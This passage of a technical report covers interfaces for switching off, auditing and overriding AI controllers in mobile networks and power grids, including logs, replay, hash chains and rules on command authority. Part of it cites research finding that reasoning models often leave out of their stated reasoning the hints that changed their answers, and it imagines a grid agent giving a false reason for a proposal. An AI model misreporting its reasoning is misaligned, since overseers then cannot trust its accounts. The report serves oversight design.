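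The network then runs without AI-based optimisation. ETSI's text describes this and going back to an earlier model as two ways to deal with a model that performs badly without interrupting service. But 3GPP defines deactivation only as disabling the function's ability to make inferences. The definition does not cover cells that are already asleep, so the operator would have to check that they have woken up and use ordinary configuration commands to wake any that have not.

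Vendor D might instead offer a single inference function for the whole region. The operator would then need the optional scope field, which two clauses describe differently. One describes it as where to activate *or deactivate* the AI, and the other as the list of places where the AI is active. Entering the city's outline could therefore switch the AI off in the city or leave it running only there.

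An entry in the inference report could look like this:

| Field | Invented value | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| inferenceOutputId | ES-20418 | Yes |
| aIMLInferenceName | Energy saving | Yes |
| inferenceOutputTime | 3 December 2026, 01:15 | Yes |
| outputResult | Cell 17-2: sleep | Yes |
| inferencePerformance | Accuracy 91 | No |
| inferenceExplanationInfo | "Low traffic forecast" | No |

The report must also identify the model that produced the output. The operator could use a few hundred such entries to check whether the complaints came from streets near sleeping cells.

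Finding out why the AI made these decisions would be harder. 3GPP describes the history as outputs with their context, such as traffic, time of day and weather, but the record has no field for traffic or weather. A vendor could put these details in the explanation, which is optional free text. 3GPP also only recommends the history function and does not require it.

### Leaving the algorithm out

3GPP could agree on this much partly because it did not standardize the AI models themselves. A note to the definitions describes the model's algorithm as "proprietary and not in scope for standardization". 3GPP also lets vendors decide how to load a model and how to format training data and detailed test results. Vendors compete on how much energy their software saves, and they can offer a common switch and a common report without revealing how they save it. They would probably have resisted the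 standard far more if it had required them to disclose their models.

This mainly makes auditors' work harder. An auditor can see that the AI put cell 17-2 to sleep at 01:15 but cannot rerun the decision, because the interface provides neither the algorithm nor the full inputs. Without a hash, the auditor also has to rely on the vendor to say which model is in service. Comparing two vendors' detailed test results may require custom software for each.

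Once an update finishes or the operator cancels it, the producer has to delete the update request, which also deletes the matching update report. Support for change notifications is optional. An auditor who arrives a month after a bad update may therefore find no record of the request unless the operator saved a copy at the time.

Auditors can still learn a lot from outside. They can compare outputs with the network's own measurements, as the operator did with the complaints. The standard also describes *inference emulation*, in which the producer runs a model in an imitation of the network and reports how it performs. An auditor could use this to see how the AI handles a football crowd or a power cut without risking real calls. But emulation is optional, and the producer supplies the environment, so an inaccurate imitation could make a poor model look good. Outside evidence will often be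 enough for an operator to decide whether to switch off an AI, but it is much weaker support for a claim that the AI will behave well in new conditions.

### Model contracts and management wraps

TM Forum, an industry association of telecoms operators and their suppliers, has developed a more general interface. Rob Claxton, chief researcher at the British operator BT, explained the motive in a talk reported by TM Forum. Claxton expected operators to have as many as hundreds of thousands of models, some linked by accident, and warned of "asleep at the wheel" accidents, in which an outside change makes a model invalid or the operator loses track of where it is running. Claxton proposed a short checklist like the one pilots use before take-off, and "management wraps", standard interfaces that fit around any AI system regardless of its vendor, model or purpose.

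A wrap would suit older products well because the AI inside it does not have to change, but the wrap can only report what it can observe. If vendor D's software never records its traffic forecast, a wrap that reads the software's outputs cannot supply the forecast later.

TM Forum's published interface is the AI Management API, TMF915. TM Forum (2021) limits its initial scope to AI already in service, particularly "model contracts". TM Forum's *TMF915A AI Management Component Suite Profile v1.0.1* (2019) defines these as a way to document and enforce the conditions an AI system needs to work correctly. A contract also sets out what should happen when a condition fails. For vendor D's product, a contract might require traffic data less than 15 minutes old. If the data feed stopped, the system would record a violation, raise an alarm and switch the AI off.

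The contract can state where a model stops being reliable, and it links that limit to an action. 3GPP's model object has no exact equivalent, and its "contexts" don't include the limit. The contract doesn't require anyone to understand the algorithm, but somebody has to know the right limits in advance.

TMF915 is less exact about the model itself. In March 2025, a researcher at the University of Patras asked on TM Forum's message board how to implement several fields that the user guide describes only as "objects" (Tziavas, 2025, *TMF915 AI Management API*). A software developer replied with an improvised format, which they said they were "blindly sending", that gave a description and a web link for each of the training data, evaluation data and deployment record. Tziavas was satisfied, but another company could reasonably choose a different format, and an operator using both companies'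 products would have to translate between them. TM Forum gives more guidance on the accompanying data sheet in *IG1232 AI Model Data Sheet Specification v1.1.0*, which covers a model's origin, performance, limitations and restrictions.

TM Forum's *TMF915B AI Management API Conformance Profile v4.0.0* (2020) sets out which parts of the interface a product must support before its maker can claim to follow it. Companies run TM Forum's test kit on their own products. TM Forum's *TMF915 API Certification Report AI Management* (2021) reports that a product from Totogi, which sells business software to telecoms companies, passed all 914 checks in 83 seconds. In one group of checks, the kit created an alarm, read it back and confirmed that the fields and values matched. Checks like these test stored records and don't show whether an AI obeys a command.

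According to Totogi's certificate, the product lets client software change or delete all seven kinds of record in the interface, including records of contract violations. Access rules may limit who can do this, but violation records that can be erased are weak evidence for an auditor.

### How O-RAN handles conflicts between applications

Neither standard specifies what should happen when two AI products work against each other. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that mobile operators founded in 2018, has done more to address this problem. Its specifications let an operator buy radio equipment, a controller and the applications that run on the controller from different companies.

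O-RAN divides control by speed. A "non-real-time" controller runs applications called rApps, which make decisions that can take a second or more. A "near-real-time" controller runs xApps, which work in cycles of between 10 milliseconds and one second. Four interfaces connect the parts:

- R1 connects rApps to the slower controller.
- A1 carries policies from the slower controller to the faster one, such as a target for service quality.
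- E2 carries measurements from base stations to the faster controller, and commands back.
- O1 carries management data such as configuration, performance and faults.

As a simple form of fallback, the base station is supposed to keep serving phones if the faster controller or the E2 link fails, though without any improvements the xApps provided.

O-RAN distinguishes three kinds of conflict between applications. In a *direct* conflict, two applications request different values for the same setting, such as one turning a cell off while another turns it on. The controller can detect this before it sends either command and apply a priority rule. In an *indirect* conflict, the applications change different settings that affect the same thing. For example, tilting an antenna and changing the handover threshold both move the boundary between two cells, so the controller may have to monitor the results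 and reverse a change that made things worse. An *implicit* conflict is even harder to handle, because one application interferes with another's goal through a side effect that nobody anticipated. O-RAN makes the controller responsible for handling these conflicts but leaves much of the method to whoever builds it.

The swinging voltage at the hypothetical utility is an indirect conflict, so a program that looked only for contradictory commands would miss it. The utility needs a way to monitor the voltage and identify which products affect it. An optional field in 3GPP's inference report could help, since it lists the equipment, times or areas that an output may affect and the measurements that may get better or worse. If vendor A's software reported in advance that a discharge at 18:00 would raise the voltage on feeders 12 to 15, vendor B's software could prepare for it, or the dispatcher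 could delay one product's action.

### Adoption and multi-vendor testing

There is little public evidence that operators use these interfaces to control AI from several vendors. At least three companies have certified products for TMF915. Besides Totogi's certificate, TM Forum issued one in July 2025 for Jio Marketplace, an Indian company's online marketplace (TM Forum, 2025), and one in June 2026 for CNOS-BSS, China Telecom's business operations system (TM Forum, 2026). None of these products is a radio controller. TM Forum's other interfaces have many more certifications. Converge Digest's *TM Forum Expands Open Digital Architecture with New Certification* reports more than 1,700 by nearly 100 companies across the whole programme. TM Forum's certification agreement states that each company tests its own product and that TM Forum does no independent testing.

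There seems to be no public report of an operator using the same TS 28.105 commands to stop AI from two vendors, in a laboratory or on a live network, though vendors may well have run such tests privately. The standard is still changing. In 2026 ruiyue, in *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19*, updated the machine-readable definition from version 19.4.0 to 19.5.0, removing and renaming several fields in the training objects. Software written for the older version may need changes.

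Work on Release 20 was at an early stage in February 2026, when NEC's *Discussion on management support for Two-sided AI/ML Model training* (2026) referred to version 0.2.0 of the underlying study. Al-Kanani and Yao list better registration and discovery of AI among the plans for the release. This would be important for an operator with thousands of models, which can't switch off an AI without knowing where it is.

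O-RAN has the most visible multi-vendor testing. Since 2019 its members have held regular "plugfests", where companies connect their products in shared laboratories. Much of the testing has covered the link between a radio unit and the rest of the base station, although some events have also run one company's applications on another company's controller. The plugfests are good evidence that products from different vendors can exchange data and commands, but weaker evidence that a misbehaving AI can be stopped, because demonstrations usually show applications working as intended.

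### What would transfer to power systems

The most useful lesson for power engineers is that 3GPP reused mobile networks' general operations for creating, reading and changing objects instead of building a new protocol for AI. TS 28.105 mostly adds new objects for those operations. A power committee could extend IEC 61850 in the same way. It could also copy the separation between a model and the function that runs it, the minimum gain for an update and the declaration of likely effects. TM Forum's contracts would be a good way to describe the limits of a battery or voltage controller.

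Leaving the algorithm out would probably appeal to power vendors as much as it did to telecoms vendors, but the two industries face different hazards. If an AI wrongly puts a cell to sleep, phones can often connect to a neighbouring cell, and the operator can wake the cell again. The harm is usually dropped calls or slow data, though it can be much worse if someone cannot reach an ambulance. A bad setting in a substation can black out a district, endanger a crew working on a line or overheat a transformer, and restoring the old setting does not repair the transformer.

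Several of 3GPP's choices therefore look too loose for the power sector. A power-sector standard would have to require that an AI can be switched off and its history read, and that records of updates are kept after the updates end. It would also have to define the scope of a shutdown unambiguously, since a dispatcher who stops the wrong feeders could make a fault worse. On and off states would not be enough. A sleeping cell only has to wake up when its AI stops, but an interface for vendor A's batteries would also have to specify what happens to a discharge that is already under way.

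## What an audit record must contain

A bad decision at the hypothetical utility can damage a transformer, so the utility's audit record must contain more than 3GPP's inference report. How much more depends on what people will use the record for.

### Three uses of the same record

Suppose the evening of swinging voltage ends with an overheated transformer. To reconstruct the incident, an investigator needs a few minutes of very detailed data on each product's measurements, decisions and commands, and on what the equipment then did.

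A regulator who checks compliance needs much less detail over a much longer period. The regulator needs to know whether the utility ran only models it had tested, stayed within its limits and had an authorised person in charge. A list of every change of model, limit and authority shows most of this. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft on logging from the European standards body CEN, similarly defines traceability, for the purposes of the EU's AI Act, as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from automatic logs to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

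An engineer looking for a decline in performance mostly needs pairs of numbers, such as the voltage the controller predicted and the voltage that followed. One pair every few minutes is enough. But the series has to be long enough to show seasonal patterns, because poor performance in January may be normal for that time of year.

| Use | Data needed | Plausible retention |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing an incident | Inputs, outputs and equipment response, several times a second | 90 days, then only the periods around incidents |
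| Checking compliance | Every change of model, limit, mode and authority | Several years |
| Detecting decline | Predictions and outcomes, every few minutes | Two years or more, to compare seasons |

Ninety days is a compromise, since some damage takes much longer to appear. Overheating ages the paper insulation in a transformer, which may fail years later. If a possible harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires the logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. However, the draft counts damage to infrastructure as harm only when it can injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights, so the rule might not cover a transformer whose failure does neither. The utility could cover this gap cheaply by keeping one temperature reading a minute for the transformer's whole life.

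### One entry, field by field

The inputs and outputs that CISA and its partners want logged, along with timestamps, are a good start for software that only advises. For an AI controller, eight fields would cover all three uses. Here is how an entry for vendor A's batteries could look, with invented values:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 18 Nov 2026, 18:05:00.12 UTC, clock within 10 ms |
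| Controller identity | Battery AI, vendor A, unit 1 |
| Model version and hash | 2026-11b, 9f3c…07e1 |
| Inputs used | Price, state of charge and 38 other signals, each with its own time and quality mark |
| Output | Discharge 260 MW |
| Limits applied | Capped at 200 MW by the utility's limit |
| Command executed | Yes: the meter read 198 MW at 18:05:04 |
| Authority | AI in control; dispatcher at desk 2 responsible |

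The record must contain the input values that the controller used. A utility's data archive may hold slightly different values, because it receives them later or staff correct them afterwards. Each input also needs its own timestamp. Vendor C's agent proposed moving customers based on data that was two minutes old, and an entry with only the time of the proposal would not show this.

Separate fields for the model's output and the limits help auditors detect decline. If vendor A's log recorded only the final 200 MW, nobody would notice that the model's output had begun to exceed its limit every evening.

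The record should use data from the equipment, in this case the battery's meter, to show whether the batteries carried out the command, because the AI product only has data on what it sent. CEN's draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, so a command that the batteries did not carry out would also need an entry. The last field names the person responsible as well as the AI, so that an investigator can find out who could have stopped the action.

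### Clocks that agree

Suppose the batteries start to discharge at 18:05:04.0 and vendor B's software lowers the voltage at 18:05:06.5. If vendor B's clock is three seconds slow, its log gives the time as 18:05:03.5. Vendor B's software then appears to have acted first, and the investigator may blame the wrong product.

Unsynchronised clocks are a familiar problem on power grids. After the blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada, investigators had to piece together the sequence of events from thousands of records, many from recorders whose clocks were not synchronised. The North American reliability standard for disturbance monitoring, PRC-002, now requires recorders' clocks to stay within 2 milliseconds of UTC.

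The clock precision needed depends on how fast the events happen. If every clock is within 10 milliseconds of UTC, two clocks can disagree by at most 20 milliseconds, so their timestamps give the correct order for any two events further apart than that. This is enough for controllers whose data arrives every 100 milliseconds, and ordinary network time services can usually achieve it. Protective relays act faster and need the tighter limit. Engineers who compare the waveforms at two ends of a line need clocks that agree to about a microsecond, because on a 60 Hz grid an error of one millisecond shifts the angle between two waves by 21.6 degrees.

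A common interface could therefore set 10 milliseconds for AI controllers and leave the stricter figures to the equipment that needs them. It should also require UTC. Vendor B's 40 devices keep local time, which repeats an hour every autumn in places with daylight saving time. For vendor A's cloud service, the record needs both the time a command is sent and the time it arrives, because the delay in reaching the batteries varies.

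### How much data the utility would store

Suppose the three products together use 200 signals, four from each of the 40 feeders and 40 from the batteries. Each reading takes 8 bytes, and the utility records every signal ten times a second.

200 × 8 × 10 = 16,000 bytes a second

16,000 × 86,400 seconds = about 1.4 GB a day, or about 500 GB a year

A year of this fits on one ordinary disk. A single timestamp for each set of 200 readings adds 0.5%, although a separate 8-byte timestamp for every reading would double the total. If each of vendor B's 40 controllers logged its decisions in a one-kilobyte entry every minute, the entries would add less than 60 MB a day. Storing the models takes more space, but even a 1 GB model that the vendor replaced every week would need only 52 GB a year.

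Recording waveforms from all 200 signals, at 4,800 two-byte samples a second each, would produce about 166 GB a day, roughly 120 times as much. The usual solution is to record waveforms only when something happens, and two industries already have shared formats for this.

### COMTRADE and vehicle data recorders

COMTRADE is the power industry's common format for recording grid disturbances. The American engineering association IEEE first published it in 1991, and it is now a joint standard with IEC. When a fault occurs, a relay or recorder saves the waveforms from shortly before the fault until shortly after it. A configuration file lists each channel's name, unit and scale, along with the sampling rate and the trigger time, and a data file holds the samples. If the scale factor is 0.01 kV and the offset is zero, a stored value of 11,500 means 115 kV. An engineer can open files from several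 manufacturers in one viewer and line up the waveforms.

COMTRADE leaves the design of the relay to its maker, and a common AI record would need to leave the design of the controller to its vendor in much the same way. A COMTRADE file could store vendor A's inputs and outputs as ordinary channels, but it has no standard field for the model version or for who held authority. Those would have to go in its free-text or private sections, where another vendor's software might not find them.

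Self-driving vehicles are a closer precedent, since their recorders cover software that makes decisions. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the international vehicle rules forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules include a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). According to a summary of the guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the system records time-stamped events, such as switching the automation on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and fallback responses. It also records continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision.

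A proposal to amend the draft regulation, which UNECE discussed in spring 2026, would have made camera images compulsory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after. To save anything from before a trigger, a recorder has to keep overwriting a short buffer, then preserve it when the trigger occurs. The EU's rules for conventional crash recorders, on EUR-Lex, describe such a buffer and require the recorder to note when a sensor has failed. That note would be just as useful on a grid, where a missing voltage reading must not look like zero volts.

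In the most relevant provision, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that people must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data is in the vehicle or elsewhere. It recommends internationally recognised standards but does not require them, so two carmakers could still choose different public ones. This is still much better than the dispatcher's position with vendor A's website. The regulators also agreed on a recorder without first agreeing on numerical requirements for how well the software must drive. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of one of the drafts, notes that the draft had a data storage section but no quantitative performance requirements.

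Manufacturers have objected to the amount of data that must be kept. CLEPA, which represents Europe's car suppliers, warns in *Shaping the standard* (2026) that excessive retention would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), CLEPA and OICA, which represents carmakers, argue that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for data that a truck must keep for several months. The cost argument is weaker for a utility, which has to equip a few control rooms and substations rather than millions of cars.

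A trigger that waited for voltage to leave its permitted band would have missed the early swings at the hypothetical utility, because every reading was still acceptable. The utility would do better to record all 200 signals continuously at the lower rate and use triggers only to record waveforms.

### ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging

Neither precedent was written for learned grid controllers. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers logging for all kinds of AI systems. It groups the triggers for a log entry under operation (such as software errors and unusual inputs), automated monitoring (such as attacks, drift and inputs outside the intended domain) and human oversight. An entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity rating. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that logs must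 record how the system handled an error, including retries, fallback mechanisms and recovery steps.

Much of this would suit the utility, but the draft leaves the details to each vendor. Vendors choose which events to log according to risk. Timestamps must have "appropriate" accuracy, and the vendor has to justify its choice in the documentation. An annex offers a data structure only as an example, and VDE notes that the standard imposes no fixed schema. Vendors A and B could therefore both comply and still give the dispatcher incompatible logs.

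This flexibility exists because, as ISO/IEC's introduction points out, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. A power-sector standard could allow for this by requiring a small core of fields, such as the eight above, and letting vendors add more.

The draft requires vendors to document what happens when the log's memory fills up, but the power sector should have a firmer rule. Vendor B's small field devices should probably overwrite the oldest entries and raise an alarm, because they need to keep controlling voltage even when the log is full. It would be much worse for a device to stop logging without raising an alarm.

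The standard is complete or nearly so. National bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage. DIN's undated German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, with the European version still a final draft. CEN's own logging draft, which incorporates ISO/IEC 24970 by reference, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027.

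### Replaying a decision

With the right data, an investigator can go beyond reading a decision and run it again. *Replay* means giving the stored inputs to the stored model and checking whether it produces the same output:

1. Find the model file whose hash matches the one in the entry.
2. Restore the software and settings that surrounded it.
3. Feed in the recorded inputs.
4. Compare the result with the recorded output.

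If vendor A's model again returns 260 MW, the entry is consistent with the model and the inputs. If it returns 120 MW, the entry is incomplete or wrong. Perhaps nobody recorded one of the inputs, or the model that ran was not the one in the log. The investigator can also change one input at a time. If the model still returns 260 MW at yesterday's lower price, the price jump probably did not cause the discharge.

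Several things can defeat replay:

| Obstacle | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Vendor C's language model words its proposal differently each time | Record the random seed and settings, or repeat many times and compare the spread |
| Remote model | Vendor C rents its model from another company, which withdraws it | A contract that keeps old versions available |
| Hidden state | Vendor B's software adjusts itself to the past hour's voltage | Save the internal state regularly, plus all inputs since |
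| Deleted version | Vendor A overwrites last month's model | Keep every version that has controlled equipment |

CISA and its partners note that engineers build randomness into language models so that the same input does not always produce the same response. Removing it does not guarantee identical results, because different computers can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. For vendor A's batteries, a difference of 0.01 MW would be harmless, so the standard should set a tolerance. For vendor C's agent, however, a tiny rounding difference can change one word of a proposal and then the rest of it.

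Hidden state is the easiest obstacle to overlook. A controller like vendor B's may respond differently to the same voltage at noon and at midnight because of what happened in between. With hourly snapshots of its internal state, an investigator could start from the last one before the decision in question and work through at most an hour of inputs.

Replay can't show that a decision was sensible, because a badly trained model will make the same mistake every time and its replay will still match the record.

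### Detecting changes to the record

After an expensive failure, the vendor and the utility may both have reasons to alter the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself together with the previous entry's hash:

hash 501 = H(entry 501 + hash 500)

If someone later changes entry 500 from 260 MW to 160 MW, hash 500 no longer matches. Correcting hash 500 breaks hash 501, and so on to the end of the log. Entries can contain a hash of bulky data instead of the data, so the utility can delete readings after 90 days without breaking the chain.

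Anyone who controls the whole of a hash-chained log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. The logging system therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to somebody else. One 32-byte hash an hour comes to 768 bytes a day, which a regulator or grid operator could store for decades. A forger could then rewrite at most the past hour without contradicting the outside copy.

Digital signatures add proof of origin. Each controller signs its entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The private key should be kept in a chip from which neither vendor nor utility staff can copy it. This is fairly simple for vendor B's field devices. Vendor A runs both the AI and its logging in its own cloud, so the utility should add a second signature when it receives each entry. The safest arrangement is for the controller to sign entries, the utility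 to store the log and an outside body to hold the hourly hashes, so that no single party can rewrite old entries unnoticed.

VeritasChain Standards Organization has published an open framework that combines these methods for AI decisions. Its first two formats are for trading and AI-generated content, and it has none yet for power systems. The announcement describes the design and gives no results from live use, although the underlying cryptography is well established.

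Chaining log entries together cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote, or prove that an entry was true when written. Numbering entries consecutively and writing a "still running" entry at regular intervals make gaps easier to spot. To catch a false entry, an investigator needs independent evidence, such as the utility's own meter readings.

### A complete record without an explanation

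An engineer may not be able to work out why the model chose 260 MW, even from an accurate record that replays perfectly. Vendor A's model might combine 40 inputs through millions of learned numbers. Researchers have tools that estimate how much each input contributed, but CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether these are good enough for operational technology. Engineers can get more direct evidence by changing inputs during replay, though this becomes slow when several inputs matter only in combination.

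Vendor C's agent can write out its reasons, but these may not be what led to its decision. It might propose moving customers "because feeder 12 is overloaded" when the real cause was something else, such as the order in which the feeders appeared in its instructions. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested for this kind of mismatch by slipping hints into questions and looking at cases where the hints changed the models' answers. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and current ones may have quite different rates, but a utility has no good reason to assume the problem has gone away.

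The record should still keep the stated reasons, because the dispatcher read them before approving the switching. They belong with the agent's outputs, and an investigator should test them like any other claim. If the agent proposes the same switching with half the load on feeder 12, the overload was probably not the reason.

### Trade secrets and sealed access

Vendors can fairly object that this logging could help competitors copy their models. Vendor A's inputs and outputs provide an example of its trading strategy every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and a competitor could train its own model to imitate them. A stored copy of the model would be even more valuable to a competitor.

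The utility also has sensitive information to protect. CISA and its partners warn that voltage, pressure and similar measurements can reveal an organisation's activities, and that an AI model trained on them may retain them longer than intended. A detailed log would also help an attacker learn how the controllers respond.

Most of the record can stay open to the utility without exposing the model. The utility already owns the voltage readings and needs to know what its batteries did, which model version was running and which limits applied. The model file, its internal state and any purchased forecasts could go into a sealed archive that only investigators may open.

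One way to seal the archive is to split its key into three parts, held by the vendor, the utility and the regulator, so that any two parts open it. Investigators could then get in even if vendor A refused to cooperate or went bankrupt, but the utility could not look inside on its own. The vendor might worry that the other two would open the archive too readily, so the contract should limit the grounds for opening it, and the log should record every opening. For especially sensitive models, investigators could run replays on a secure computer that returns outputs without releasing the model. ISO/IEC's draft supports part of this approach. According to VDE, it allows outsiders access to logs only with permission, and only if they can keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

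Access to sealed fields is slow, which is acceptable for an investigation that lasts months. The dispatcher has only minutes and needs the time, output, limits, execution and authority fields unsealed from the start.

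## Who may override a controller, and how control changes hands

The authority field in the audit record is only useful if the equipment follows rules about whose commands to obey. Substations have long had such rules, because closing a breaker remotely at the wrong moment can kill someone working on the line. IEC 61850 expresses them as data that devices from any manufacturer can report. The rules cover much of what an AI controller needs, but they don't rank a person above an automatic system.

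### Local, station and remote control

Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, describe four places a command can come from. A worker can operate the equipment by hand. The other three are the bay (the cabinet that controls one breaker or feeder), the station's own control room, and a remote control centre. A few data objects determine which of these a device obeys:

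| Setting that is on | Device obeys, in single-level mode | Device obeys, in multi-level mode |
|---|---|---|
| Loc on the breaker itself | Manual operation only | Manual operation only |
| Loc on the breaker's control node | Bay | Bay |
| LocSta | Station | Station and bay |
| None | Remote | Remote, station and bay |

Manual operation at the equipment works in every row. Each command also carries the sender's identifier and a category number, called orCat:

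| Sender's location | Person | Automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Bay | 1 | 4 |
| Station | 2 | 5 |
| Remote | 3 | 6 |

Category 7 is for maintenance tools and category 8 for unidentified senders. Corna and Oliveira, who work for SEL, set a device to accept commands only from the bay, then sent it commands from each level. The device carried out commands in categories 1 and 4. It rejected those in categories 2, 3, 5 and 6 as "blocked by hierarchy" and those in category 8 for lack of access authority. A dispatcher could tell at once from these reasons whether someone on site had taken control or the dispatcher's own credentials were at fault. Corna and Oliveira say older protocols such as Modbus and DNP3 cannot trace where a command came from.

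In these tests, a person and an automatic system at the same level had equal authority, so the dispatcher (category 3) has no priority over vendor A's AI (category 6). Some products give automatic systems even more freedom. An ABB manual on ManualsHive lists the categories that one device accepts in each switch position, and every position, including "Local" and "Off", accepts 4, 5 and 6. A technician who turns that switch to "Local" locks out the remote dispatcher but not a remote AI.

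Members of the IEC 61850 users' group have discussed this difference in a thread that Rodriguez del Castillo opened with *Clarifications on the local/remote concept 2/8*. One comment calls blocking automatic commands "an implementation issue". Another member, Tom Berry, proposed that devices should normally treat automatic commands like an operator's, with an optional setting for customers who want something else. For AI controllers, a common interface should make the blocking compulsory.

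### Select before operate

For important equipment, IEC 61850 offers a two-step command called *select before operate*. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, the documentation for a control-room product, explains the sequence:

1. The sender selects the object, such as a breaker.
2. The device reserves the object for that sender for a fixed time.
3. The sender issues the operate command before the time runs out.
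4. The device releases the object when the command ends or the time expires.

Between the two steps, the device can check that the sender has authority and that the action is safe. The message contains the desired value, the sender's category and identifier, a sequence number, a time stamp and a test flag. In the version with "enhanced security", the device also reports whether the operation succeeded. NettedAutomation (2015) points out that the name is misleading, because this version has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

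The reservation prevents two people from operating one breaker at the same time, but it could delay an override. According to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*, only the client that selected an object can change its state. If vendor A's software selects a battery and the reservation lasts 30 seconds, the dispatcher may have to wait that long. Direct control avoids the wait by skipping the selection, but according to WinCC OA, it cannot prevent conflicts between clients that send commands at the same time.

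### Three senders and one battery

Suppose one of the hypothetical utility's batteries, rated at 20 MW, is connected to feeder 12. Vendor A's AI uses it for trading, vendor B's AI may use it to correct voltage, and the dispatcher can also command it. All three count as remote senders.

| Time | Sender | Command | Battery's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:05:00 | Vendor A's AI | Discharge 20 MW | Discharges 20 MW |
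| 18:05:20 | Dispatcher | Discharge 5 MW | Discharges 5 MW |
| 18:05:30 | Vendor B's AI | Charge 5 MW | Charges 5 MW |
| 18:10:00 | Vendor A's AI | Discharge 18 MW | Discharges 18 MW |

Every command is valid, so the battery obeys the latest one. The dispatcher's order lasts ten seconds, and no device reports an error. A simple ranking would settle the conflict. The one below is the author's proposal:

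1. Protection and safety interlocks
2. A person at the equipment
3. The dispatcher responsible for the device
4. The one AI controller assigned to the device
5. Other AI controllers, which may send requests but not commands

Putting protection first matches existing practice. Under a clarification that the users' group proposed on UCAIug, the local/remote setting does not affect trip signals, which open a breaker during a fault.

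A higher-ranked sender must also be able to cancel a lower-ranked sender's reservation, and the lower-ranked sender must stay locked out until the higher-ranked one hands control back. With these rules, the battery in the example would reject the commands at 18:05:30 and 18:10:00 and keep discharging 5 MW. The main drawback is that a dispatcher might forget the override and leave the battery discharging until it is empty. A reminder every 15 minutes would be safer than automatically returning control to the AI, because the problem that prompted the override may still be there.

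This ranking settles only what O-RAN calls direct conflicts, so it would not stop the swinging voltage from the earlier example.

### Four grades of override

The dispatcher often needs something milder than taking over completely. A common interface should offer at least four grades:

| Grade | Example | What the AI still does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto one action | Reject the 18:10 discharge | Everything else | The AI orders the same action again five minutes later |
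| Narrow the limits | Cap discharge at 8 MW | Chooses any output up to 8 MW | The cap may be wrong for a later emergency |
| Freeze the output | Hold at 5 MW | Calculates, without effect | Conditions change while the output does not |
| Take full control | Dispatcher sets the output | Calculates, or nothing | The dispatcher has to do the AI's work |

A veto suits slow decisions, such as vendor C's switching proposals, but is useless for actions that take milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of stopping a cascading electrical failure, where people are too slow to act. People have to set the limits for such actions in advance.

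Freezing is attractive when nobody yet knows what is wrong, but it needs a time limit. A battery with 10 MWh left can hold 5 MW for only two hours. Narrower limits are probably the best first response to most problems, because they reduce the possible harm without giving the dispatcher another device to run. When an AI is subject to several limits, the tightest should apply, but an AI's own limits should never bind the dispatcher.

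### The handover in ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification also known as TS 8200, gives a general framework for handing over control. It sets two conditions for a controllable AI system. The system has to show its state to whoever is going to control it, and it has to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. (Confusingly, the specification uses "controller" for the person or outside system in charge of the AI.)

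A transfer consists of *disengagement*, in which one party releases the controls, and *engagement*, in which another takes them. If vendor A's software lets go before the dispatcher has taken over, nobody is steering the battery. If the two overlap, both are. ISO/IEC also defines an *atomic operation*, which either happens completely or doesn't happen at all, and a power-sector interface could apply this idea to the handover:

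1. The dispatcher's system requests control of the battery.
2. The battery reports its output, stored energy, limits and any command under way.
3. The dispatcher's system sends its first setpoint.
4. The battery changes the name in its authority field and adopts the setpoint in a single step, then informs both parties.

If the confirmation is lost, the dispatcher does not know who is in control, and TS 8200 classifies uncertain states as unsafe. The battery stores the authority field, so the dispatcher's system can read the field again before it sends anything else.

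The specification also defines an unsafe "out of control" state, in which a system can't receive or carry out instructions, for example because a communication link has broken. Vendor A's cloud service could therefore be out of control even while its trading decisions were sensible.

The *cost* of control includes time, energy and side effects. If the dispatcher needs 30 seconds to take over each of vendor B's 40 controllers, taking over all 40 feeders takes 20 minutes. One group command would take seconds, but it would make the dispatcher responsible for all 40 feeders at once. TS 8200 provides only principles and approaches, so a power committee would still have to define the messages.

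### Bumpless transfer

Even a perfectly timed handover can jolt the equipment if the incoming controller's first output differs from the outgoing controller's last one. Engineers avoid this with *bumpless transfer*, which sets the incoming controller's internal state so that the two outputs match.

Suppose vendor B's AI is holding down the voltage on feeder 12 by making an inverter absorb 500 kvar of reactive power. (Absorbing reactive power lowers voltage, and kvar is its unit.) The voltage is 122 V, the target is 120 V and the upper limit is 126 V. The fallback is a conventional proportional-integral controller, which recalculates once a second:

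output = K × error + I

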